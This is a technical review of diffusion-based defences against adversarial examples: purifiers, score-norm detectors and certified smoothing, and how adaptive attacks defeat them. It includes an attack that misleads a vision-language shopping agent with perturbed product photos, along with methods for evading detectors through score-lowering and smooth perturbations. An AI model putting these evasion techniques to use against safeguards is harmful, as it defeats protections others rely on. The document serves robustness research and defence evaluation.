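In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues compared SSNI and DiffCAP with fixed noise levels that had the same accuracy on clean inputs. They used an AI agent built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent saw an image of a shop page with five products and had to choose the one named in the search box. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it.

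The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The changes were visible, but two annotators still recognised the products at least as accurately as in clean photos. The attacker tried eight perturbations on each page, and a defence counted as successful only if it withstood the worst of them. Five were smooth, low-frequency patterns, and the attacker optimised the other three to survive JPEG compression, resizing, blur and noise. The attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence.

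Diffusion models work at a fixed image size, so Lin and colleagues split each page into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and purified each tile separately. The table gives accuracy on 200 clean pages and 60 attacked ones, with 95% confidence intervals for the attacked pages.

| Defence | Clean pages | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| SSNI | 90.5% | 56.7% [43.3, 68.3] |
| Fixed, 175 timesteps | 90.5% | 75.0% [63.3, 85.0] |
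| Fixed, 48 timesteps | 91.5% | 33.3% [21.7, 45.0] |
| DiffCAP | 92.0% | 30.0% [18.3, 41.7] |
| Fixed, 100 timesteps | 92.0% | 51.7% [38.3, 65.0] |

The fixed noise level of 175 timesteps was 18.3 points more robust than SSNI at the same accuracy on clean pages (interval 8.3 to 30.0). On 273 new attacked pages, the difference was 17.9 points (interval 12.8 to 23.4). This is strong evidence that SSNI's choice of noise was worse than a fixed level for these attacks.

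DiffCAP offered almost no protection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 43 of the 60 pages, so the agent was right on at most 28%. Lin and colleagues tried five versions of DiffCAP's stopping rule with different embeddings and thresholds, but the best reached only 35.0% accuracy.

The second fixed level, 48 timesteps, was the average that SSNI chose on the attacked pages. SSNI was 23.3 points more robust than this level, so varying the noise had some effect. This is probably because SSNI gives photographs more noise than the rest of the page, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Before the attack, it chose an average of 78.5 timesteps on tiles over the photo that the attacker would alter. The smooth perturbations raised this by only 0.8 timesteps, with an interval from almost zero to 1.8. The EPS norm evidently responded to the detail in the photographs and hardly at all to the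 attack.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether it helps to estimate where an image needs noise. Divide-and-Conquer, the most robust purifier in their main comparison, adds more noise to the regions that the vision-language model responds to most strongly. Its robust accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 84.2% when it treated all regions alike, a difference of 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2). On the new pages the difference was 1.6 points (interval −0.7 to 4.0), so any benefit is probably small.

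With a second vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only the three perturbations optimised to survive processing, SSNI kept 30.0% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a fixed noise level of 200 timesteps. This comparison somewhat favours the fixed level, because its accuracy on clean pages didn't match SSNI's.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knew the defence and computed exact gradients through all the denoising steps. On 20 pages, accuracy fell from 45.0% to 30.0% (interval 10.0 to 50.0) with SSNI and from 25.0% to 10.0% (interval 0 to 25.0) with DiffCAP. With a fixed noise level of 200 timesteps, it fell from 85.0% to 50.8% (interval 38.3 to 63.3) on 60 pages. The intervals for SSNI and the fixed level overlap, and the sets of pages differ, so it is unclear from this test which is more robust to an informed attacker. When the attack on the fixed level ran for three times as many steps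 and added a restart, accuracy on a set of 20 pages fell by another 15 points, so the original attack had not found the worst perturbations.

Fu and colleagues had reported much better results for DiffCAP under an adaptive attack. With BPDA and EOT at 8/255, OpenFlamingo's caption score on one dataset was 83.4, compared with 92.4 on clean images. The attack budget was smaller, and BPDA may have been weaker than an attack with exact gradients.

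### Purifying only the recordings that look suspicious

A purifier can also set the amount of noise based on the output of the model it protects. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) does this for deepfake detectors, which distinguish genuine speech from synthetic speech. The attacker adds a small perturbation to a synthetic recording so that the detector accepts it as genuine.

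The DGAP method first purifies a recording lightly and measures how far the detector's "genuine" score falls. Light purification should hardly affect an unmodified recording, but it should disrupt a perturbation and make the score fall sharply. If the fall is within the normal range for unattacked recordings, DGAP passes the original recording on unchanged. Otherwise, it purifies the original recording much more strongly.

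This separated attacked from unattacked recordings well when the attacker ignored the defence. DGAP flagged 90% to 94% of attacked recordings for the three deepfake detectors tested. It flagged 5.1% and 2.1% of unattacked recordings for two detectors, but 23.9% for the third.

Kayhan and Yan measured performance by the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts synthetic speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. With DiffPure at one strength for all recordings, the average rates under three attacks were 8.5%, 8.1% and 25.2% for the three detectors. DGAP reduced them to 3.8%, 3.5% and 18.8%, respectively. An ablation on one detector, AASIST, shows where the gain comes from.

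| Purification | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings, 160 timesteps | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| All recordings, 280 timesteps | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Flagged recordings only, 280 timesteps | 2.3% | 9.3% |

Flagged recordings receive the same treatment in the last two rows. The drop from 24.4% to 9.3% must therefore come mainly from leaving genuine recordings unchanged, since the error rate under attack also includes errors on genuine recordings. As with SSNI on CIFAR-10, much of the benefit comes from avoiding unnecessary changes to inputs that nobody has attacked.

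DGAP flagged only about a third of attacked recordings when the attacker knew the defence. The attacker found perturbations that kept the fall in the score just below the threshold. Under this attack, DGAP's error rate for AASIST was 25.0%, little better than DiffPure's 26.7% and worse than the 16.7% from rounding the audio values. The attack used BPDA for only 20 steps, and Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack could do more damage.

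### Why the findings may differ

The type of perturbation probably explains most of the difference between the two sets of SSNI results. The score norm rose with the PGD budget on CIFAR-10, where a stronger perturbation looks like stronger noise. Smooth changes to the shop pages barely affected the norm, even at eight times that budget. ADP's detection threshold had missed many blurred images in the same way.

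SSNI did much better when Lin and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on photographs containing text. It kept 84.7% accuracy (interval 78.6 to 90.5), close to Divide-and-Conquer's 87.6%. DiffCAP kept 60.6%, and the undefended model 22.8%. However, the results for this test don't include a fixed noise level, so SSNI may have succeeded by adding enough noise overall.

DiffCAP's failure on the shop pages probably has a different cause. Some of the perturbations there could survive noise by design, so the embedding could remain stable but wrong. Fu and colleagues set the threshold on attacks that light noise disrupts more easily.

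The benefit of choosing the noise for each input also depends on how much noise harms clean inputs. On the shop pages, 175 timesteps reduced accuracy on clean pages by only 2.5 points, so even a perfect method for sparing them could gain little. DiffPure reduces clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10, and AASIST's error rate on unattacked audio recordings was more than three times as high after strong purification as with the best uniform setting. Choosing the noise for each input could help more in those cases, provided that the signal still detects the attack.

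## How well do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Diffusion purifiers are much weaker against informed attackers than they appeared in their first tests. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 70.64% in 2022 but only 41.76% in a test from May 2026, compared with about 65% for adversarially trained classifiers of the same size. Researchers have tested detectors much less against attackers who try to evade them. In the earliest such test, an attacker could lower the score norm with almost no drawback.

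### Why a failed attack can look like robustness

An attack that fails because its gradients are wrong produces the same high robust accuracy as one that fails because the defence is good. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) explains why purifiers make wrong gradients likely. DiffPure runs its score network about 100 times on each CIFAR-10 image, so a gradient must pass back through thousands of layers, where it can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. Standard software also stores every intermediate result, which soon takes more memory than a graphics processor has. And because the purifier is random, the gradient differs between runs.

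An accurate attack therefore takes a lot of computation. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used 100 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. With 100 denoising steps per run, attacking one image takes 200,000 forward passes through the score network, plus the backward passes. They report that generating such attacks can take several days.

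Most early tests used approximations to avoid this computation. BPDA treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim showed that measured robustness can depend heavily on how the attacker computes gradients. Under the same PGD attack with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with gradients computed directly through the denoising steps. SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion, appeared to raise the classifier's robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76% when they used the adjoint method. With direct gradients, accuracy was 49.28%, so the defence had made the classifier easier to attack.

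### Lee and Kim's re-test of three purifiers

When the full reverse process needed too much memory, Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shorter "surrogate process", which removes the same amount of noise in a few large steps. Its gradients are approximate, but much closer to the real ones than BPDA's. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
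|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |

BPDA gave accuracy figures that were far too high and made the defences look almost equally robust. Under BPDA, GDMP's accuracy was 75.23% without guidance, 75.59% with guidance based on pixel differences and 74.02% with guidance based on structural similarity. Under the stronger attack, the three figures were 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88%, so guidance did harm that a developer testing only with BPDA would have missed.

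AutoAttack, the usual standard for adversarially trained classifiers, was a weaker test of these defences than PGD with EOT. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT, while ADP's was 59.53% and 33.48%. Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit defences that use randomness. They recommend PGD with EOT, with gradients taken through the whole defence where memory allows and through the surrogate process otherwise.

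### DiffAttack, DiffBreak and MEFA

Kang and colleagues reached almost the same figure for DiffPure with a different method, DiffAttack. To save memory, DiffAttack stores only the image at each step of purification, then works backwards, rebuilding the calculation for one step at a time. To help with vanishing gradients, it looks for a perturbation that not only causes misclassification but also makes the partly denoised images differ as much as possible from the noised images at the same timesteps, so that the purifier reconstructs the picture badly.

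Under DiffAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88% at 8/255, from 82.81% to 71.88% at 4/255, and from 78.58% to 64.06% for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%. All of DiffPure's robust accuracies under DiffAttack are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that Kang and colleagues used only 64 images. That would give a standard error of about six points.

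The second goal probably contributed little. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) rebuilt DiffAttack with more accurate gradients and compared it with a plain attack that only tries to cause misclassification. Both attacks left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence took a majority vote over ten runs. On ImageNet, DiffAttack left 42.21% and the plain attack 32.81%, so the second goal made the attack weaker. The improvement over the adjoint method came mainly from better gradients.

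Kassis and colleagues found errors even in code that was supposed to compute exact gradients:

- Some attacks averaged over too few random runs, because standard tools purify the copies one after another. Purifying them in parallel allowed up to 128 runs per gradient on CIFAR-10.
- A common software library rounds the timesteps, so the backward calculation could call the score network at slightly different timesteps from the forward one.
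- Some purifiers use random numbers in their guidance, and the backward calculation has to reuse the same ones.
- Existing code ignored the effect of the input on the guidance. Guidance is often itself a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which software does not compute by default.

The last error explains the most extreme case, MimicDiffusion. This defence starts from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that ignores guidance gets almost no useful gradient. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% for a majority vote over 128 runs, which is worse than DiffPure.

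Du and colleagues also store the intermediate images and recompute each step, and they checked their gradients against exact ones. Their attack left DiffPure with 43.53% robust accuracy in a single run. They also tested the 1,500-step Langevin purifier that Yoon and colleagues had compared with ADP. That purifier had 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA. A version with smoother activation functions, which make gradients better behaved, had 49.80% under BPDA but only 6.08% when the attack used full gradients.

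The table lists the estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Test | Gradients | How the result was scored | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint | one run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | surrogate | one run | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | step by step | attack's own result | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | exact | one run | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | exact | wrong if any of 20 runs is wrong | 30.86% |
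| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | one run | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | 50 runs combined | 41.76% |

The single-run estimates since 2023 agree fairly well, so better gradients have changed the single-run figure little over that period. Lee and Kim used 512 images, Du and colleagues 510, and Kassis and colleagues 256, which gives standard errors of two to three points. The larger recent drop in measured robustness comes from a stricter way of scoring.

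### How to score a random defence

A purifier can give different labels for the same image from run to run, so one run per image is a noisy measure. Du and colleagues repeated a test three times on the same 60 attacked images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per image, but only from 55.00% to 58.33% when they combined 50 runs.

Kassis and colleagues argue that single runs also don't account for a practical risk, because an attacker can resubmit the same image until it gets through. A login system might block someone after ten attempts, but a spam filter often keeps no record of earlier ones. They therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. By this measure, with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, robust accuracy was 17.19% for DiffPure and 7.03% for GDMP.

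This measure suits an attacker who can try again and needs only one success, but it also counts errors that have nothing to do with the attack. In tests by Collaert and colleagues, DiffPure labelled only about 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in all ten runs, even without an attack. The 17.19% should therefore be compared with this 74%, not with the standard accuracy of about 89%.

Stopping the attack at its first success makes the measure stricter still. The attack by Kassis and colleagues ran for up to 100 steps and checked ten purifications at each, so an image could be purified 1,000 times. A system with a 99% chance of being right each time would almost certainly fail at least once. Du and colleagues object to this practice because it can exaggerate an attack's strength. They save the finished adversarial image and purify it again with fresh noise. When they re-scored DiffAttack this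 way, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 55.49% with one run and 61.57% with 50, well above the published 46.88%.

Another defence is to combine many runs into one answer, and Kassis and colleagues recommend doing this by majority vote. In their tests, this raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45% and GDMP's from 7.03% to 16.80%. The gain looks large mainly because the baseline counts a single wrong run as failure. In tests by Du and colleagues, combining 50 runs instead of using one lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 43.53% to 41.76% for ℓ∞ attacks but raised it from 70.00% to 77.65% for ℓ2 attacks. Combining runs favours the most common label, so it helps if the attack succeeds in a minority of runs and hurts if it succeeds in most.

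### Do attacks steer the diffusion model itself?

The usual defence of purification is that its output follows the distribution of natural images, so an adversarial image should rarely come out. Kassis and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the probability of an output x̂ for an input x is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−ᾱ ‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

where p is the density of natural images and ᾱ depends on the purification noise level. The first factor favours natural-looking images and the second favours images close to the input.

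Kassis and colleagues object that this assumes an accurate score. The score comes from a neural network, and an attacker can exploit its errors just as they would a classifier's. An attacker who computes gradients through the whole purifier can choose changes to the input that alter the score network's output at every later step, and so steer the reverse process towards images that the classifier misclassifies. They present a theorem that such an attack optimises the entire reverse process.

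The theorem establishes less than this interpretation suggests. The attacker's gradient includes the purifier by the chain rule, but the theorem does not establish how far the attacker can push the output. The proof also describes the network's parameters as changing with the input, although the weights stay fixed and only the outputs change.

Purification could fail even with a perfect score network. At DiffPure's usual noise level for CIFAR-10, a perturbation of the maximum allowed size still shifts the noised image by about ten standard deviations of the noise, measured along the direction of the perturbation. If the shifted image resembles a noised picture of another class, an ideal denoiser would correctly reconstruct that class. The experiments show that informed attacks work, but they don't distinguish this explanation from errors in the score network.

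The argument does explain why DiffHammer, another attack on purifiers, did no better than the plain attack when given accurate gradients. DiffHammer assumes that only some random purification paths are vulnerable and concentrates on those, which is unnecessary if the attacker can change the paths themselves. On DiffPure the two attacks differed by only three images (38.28% for DiffHammer against 39.45%), and on GDMP DiffHammer was clearly worse (25.39% against 16.80%).

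### Smooth perturbations

A majority vote gave little protection once Kassis and colleagues stopped limiting the change per pixel. They instead limited a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes from two images. Their limit was 0.05, which earlier work had found to keep changes hard to notice. They altered the image by passing it through a chain of learned filters that spread each change over neighbouring pixels, producing smooth, low-frequency perturbations.

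DiffPure's robust accuracy under a majority vote was then 2.73% with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% with all three ImageNet classifiers. These results aren't directly comparable with the 8/255 figures, because the attacker may change some pixels by more than that. Using an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help either, as robust accuracy was 0.78%.

Smooth changes probably survive purification because averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels Gaussian noise but preserves a smooth pattern. Smoothness is also why the perturbations on the shop pages barely changed the EPS norm. A smooth perturbation may therefore survive purification and leave the score norm almost unchanged, although Kassis and colleagues did not measure the norm.

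### Comparison with adversarial training

DiffPure originally appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it did worse under Lee and Kim's PGD attack. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 66.01% accuracy, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure and 55.82% for Lee and Kim's own eight-run purifier. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, the figures were 69.97%, 51.13% and 56.88%, though the best adversarially trained model of that size had used extra training data. In January 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still found that adversarially trained classifiers of the smaller size outperformed their own purifier.

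The gap is smaller for ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5. The best adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in Lee and Kim's comparison kept 78.80% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DiffPure kept 77.65% in the test by Du and colleagues, with 50 runs combined. On ImageNet, DiffPure nearly matched an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Lee and Kim's 2023 test (38.71% against 39.11%), but that test used only 20 attack steps. With 50 steps and full gradients, Du and colleagues measured 22% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, though on only 100 images.

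Combining adversarial training with purification lowered robust accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests. An adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with 100 timesteps of noise, and 52.97% with 200 timesteps. Such a classifier has learned to handle small perturbations of sharp images, but the purifier gives it images with altered detail.

Purification still protects well against attackers who don't compute gradients through it. Lee and Kim's purifier kept 89.38% accuracy under the Square attack, which only queries the model and observes its outputs.

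### ADP's score-lowering attack

An attacker who knows that a defence uses the score norm can try to keep it low. This is easier than attacking a purifier, because computing the norm takes only one pass through one network, and its exact gradient takes little compute. Yoon and colleagues tried a simple version of this attack in the 2021 paper that proposed the norm for detection.

The joint attack combines two directions at each step. One raises the classification loss, and the other follows the score towards more probable images, which should lower the score norm. For each pixel value, the attack averages the signs of the two directions, so the value moves by 2/255 if the signs agree and does not change if they disagree.

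The joint attack did hide from the detector. Yoon and colleagues found that attacked images usually have higher score norms than natural ones, but they name joint attacks as the exception. Yet ADP's robust accuracy under this attack was 70.61%, almost the same as the 70.01% under BPDA with EOT. This result is reassuring only for the version of ADP without detection, which adds full noise to every image and so doesn't depend on the norm. It also shows that an attacker can hide from the detector with an attack only 0.6 points weaker than BPDA.

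Yoon and colleagues report no result for ADP with detection under the joint attack. The published robust accuracy of 69.85% is for BPDA, which doesn't try to lower the norm. If the joint attack brings most images below the detection threshold, ADP adds only light noise to them, or possibly none. Robust accuracy would then probably be below 69.85%, perhaps far below, since it was only 6.08% with light noise under BPDA.

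Lowering the norm does not by itself defeat a purifier. When Kang and colleagues tried the same joint attack on DiffPure, which never uses the norm, robust accuracy was 72.74%, compared with 46.88% under DiffAttack. A low norm is dangerous only for defences that treat it as a sign of safety, including those that use it to decide how much noise to add.

### EPS-AD against an attacker who targets it

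Zhang and colleagues did test EPS-AD against an attacker with access to both the classifier and the detector. The attacker used PGD on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 to maximise

classification loss − α · MMD²

where MMD² is the number that EPS-AD uses to judge the image, and α sets how much the attacker cares about evading detection. With α = 0, the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and EPS-AD had an AUROC of 1.0000. With α = 1, the AUROC was 0.9154, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time.

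Zhang and colleagues conclude that EPS-AD is robust because an image close enough to natural ones to pass the detector no longer misleads the classifier. The results at the lowest and highest values of α support this, but an attacker would choose a value in between.

| Weight on evasion, α | AUROC | Attack success on the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 96% |
| 0.0000001 | 0.9859 | not reported |
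| 0.00001 | 0.9353 | not reported |
| 0.001 | 0.9284 | not reported |
| 1 | 0.9154 | 4% |

Most of the decline in AUROC happened by α = 0.00001, and increasing the weight another 100,000-fold made little difference. How well EPS-AD held up therefore depends mainly on how often the attack still fooled the classifier, and those success rates are missing. If the bell-curve calculation used for the score norm applies, an AUROC of 0.9353 means that about 31% of attacked images pass a threshold that flags 5% of natural ones. The attack could then defeat the whole system on up to about 30% of images if it still fooled the classifier nearly every time at that weight, but EPS-AD would have held up well if the attack's success had already dropped to a few per cent.

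The attack may also have been weak. Zhang and colleagues give five steps as their default for iterative attacks and don't give a different number for this test. On the same dataset, Lee and Kim attacked purifiers with 200 steps, and Du and colleagues used 100. EPS-AD adds random noise to the image, so the attacker should average gradients over several draws, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention doing this in their description of the test. The AUROC of 0.9154 is thus an upper limit on what EPS-AD would achieve against a stronger attacker at the same weight. Attacks with generative models have evaded EPS-AD without targeting it.

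### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector for perturbations up to ε could, in principle, build a similarly robust classifier for perturbations up to ε/2. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

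The construction is short. Suppose a system either rejects an image or labels it, and is robust up to ε. It accepts a natural image x and labels it correctly, and for any image within ε of x it either gives the correct label or rejects. Now take an attacked image x′ within ε/2 of x, and do the following:

1. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts.
2. Output the label of that image.

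The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is also within ε/2 of x′, so it is within ε of x, and its label must be correct because the system accepted it.

This classifier is impossible to run in practice because it has too many images to check. For a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values can take nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images. The theorem therefore does not rule out that robust detection is practical while robust classification takes too much computation. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so a claim of robust detection implies that the same data are sufficient for robust classification.

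For example, suppose a detector for perturbations up to 8/255 wrongly rejects 5% of natural images, the classifier behind it mislabels another 4%, and an attacker can defeat the system on a further 1%. The construction then gives a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. DiffAttack showed that DiffPure's robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 71.88%.

Tramèr applied the same check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Weak tests are a more likely explanation than a breakthrough in robust classification, though the check doesn't prove the claims false.

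An AUROC near 1 doesn't by itself imply such a classifier. The theorem requires the detector to withstand every perturbation within the budget, whereas an AUROC measures performance only on the perturbations that particular attacks found. EPS-AD's AUROC of 1.0000 at 4/255 was measured against ordinary PGD, so it is compatible with the theorem. If the result held against all attackers, it would imply a nearly perfect classifier at 2/255, which is a good reason not to assume that it does.

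### Attackers who don't know about the detector

A detector can still be useful if it stops only uninformed attackers. Many attackers may reuse published code or craft images on their own network, and they have to learn about the detector before they can try to evade it. EPS-AD detected almost all images crafted on a different classifier, and Kayhan and Yan's system flagged over 90% of attacked recordings until the attacker took the defence into account. AUROC is a reasonable measure of how well a detector works against uninformed attackers.

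These defences are more useful the longer the attacker doesn't know how they work. EPS-AD and DiffPure rely on publicly available diffusion models, so an attacker who guesses the method can reproduce most of it. An attacker who can submit many images can also learn from which ones the system rejects. Kassis and colleagues suggest keeping part of the purifier's random process private, but warn that this must not merely hide the gradients, because many earlier defences that did so were broken.

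A detector that fails against informed attackers can make a system less robust if the system weakens its other protections whenever the detector doesn't flag an image. ADP with detection does this by adding less noise to images with a low norm. If a system instead purifies every image and uses the detector only to reject some of them, an attacker who evades the detector leaves the system no less robust than it would be without one, although the detector still rejects some natural images.

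### What certified guarantees cover

Randomized smoothing, the source of ADP's mathematical guarantee, avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. If each noisy copy of an image gets the winning label with probability p, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, whatever the attacker knows. The proof holds for any denoiser, so an inaccurate score network only makes p smaller.

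The system has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Even if every run gives the same label, p might be slightly below 1, which limits the radius that can be certified. The table gives the largest R that can be certified with 99.9% confidence, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Runs, all with the same label | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
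| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 |

A full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so at σ = 0.25 the guarantee would not cover it even after 100,000 runs. More noise extends the certified radius but destroys detail. With smoothing, ADP's accuracy on unattacked images was 86% at σ = 0.25, 62% at 0.5 and 27% at 1.0. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 75%, 65% and 47%, so ADP was more accurate only at σ = 0.25. Yoon and colleagues used 100 runs per image on 100 images and rightly call their certified accuracies approximate.

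The guarantee covers only the vote over many noisy copies, not a system that purifies each image once. Kassis and colleagues add that thousands of runs per image are too slow for most uses, and that some changes people can't notice are larger than the certified radius. Their smooth perturbations show why limiting ℓ2 length is a poor substitute for limiting what people can see.

The proof also assumes the same noise level for every input. If the score norm sets the noise level, as in ADP with detection and SSNI, a perturbation can change that level as well as the image, and the formula for R no longer applies. A defender who wants this guarantee needs either a fixed noise level or a different proof that accounts for how much an attacker can change the norm.
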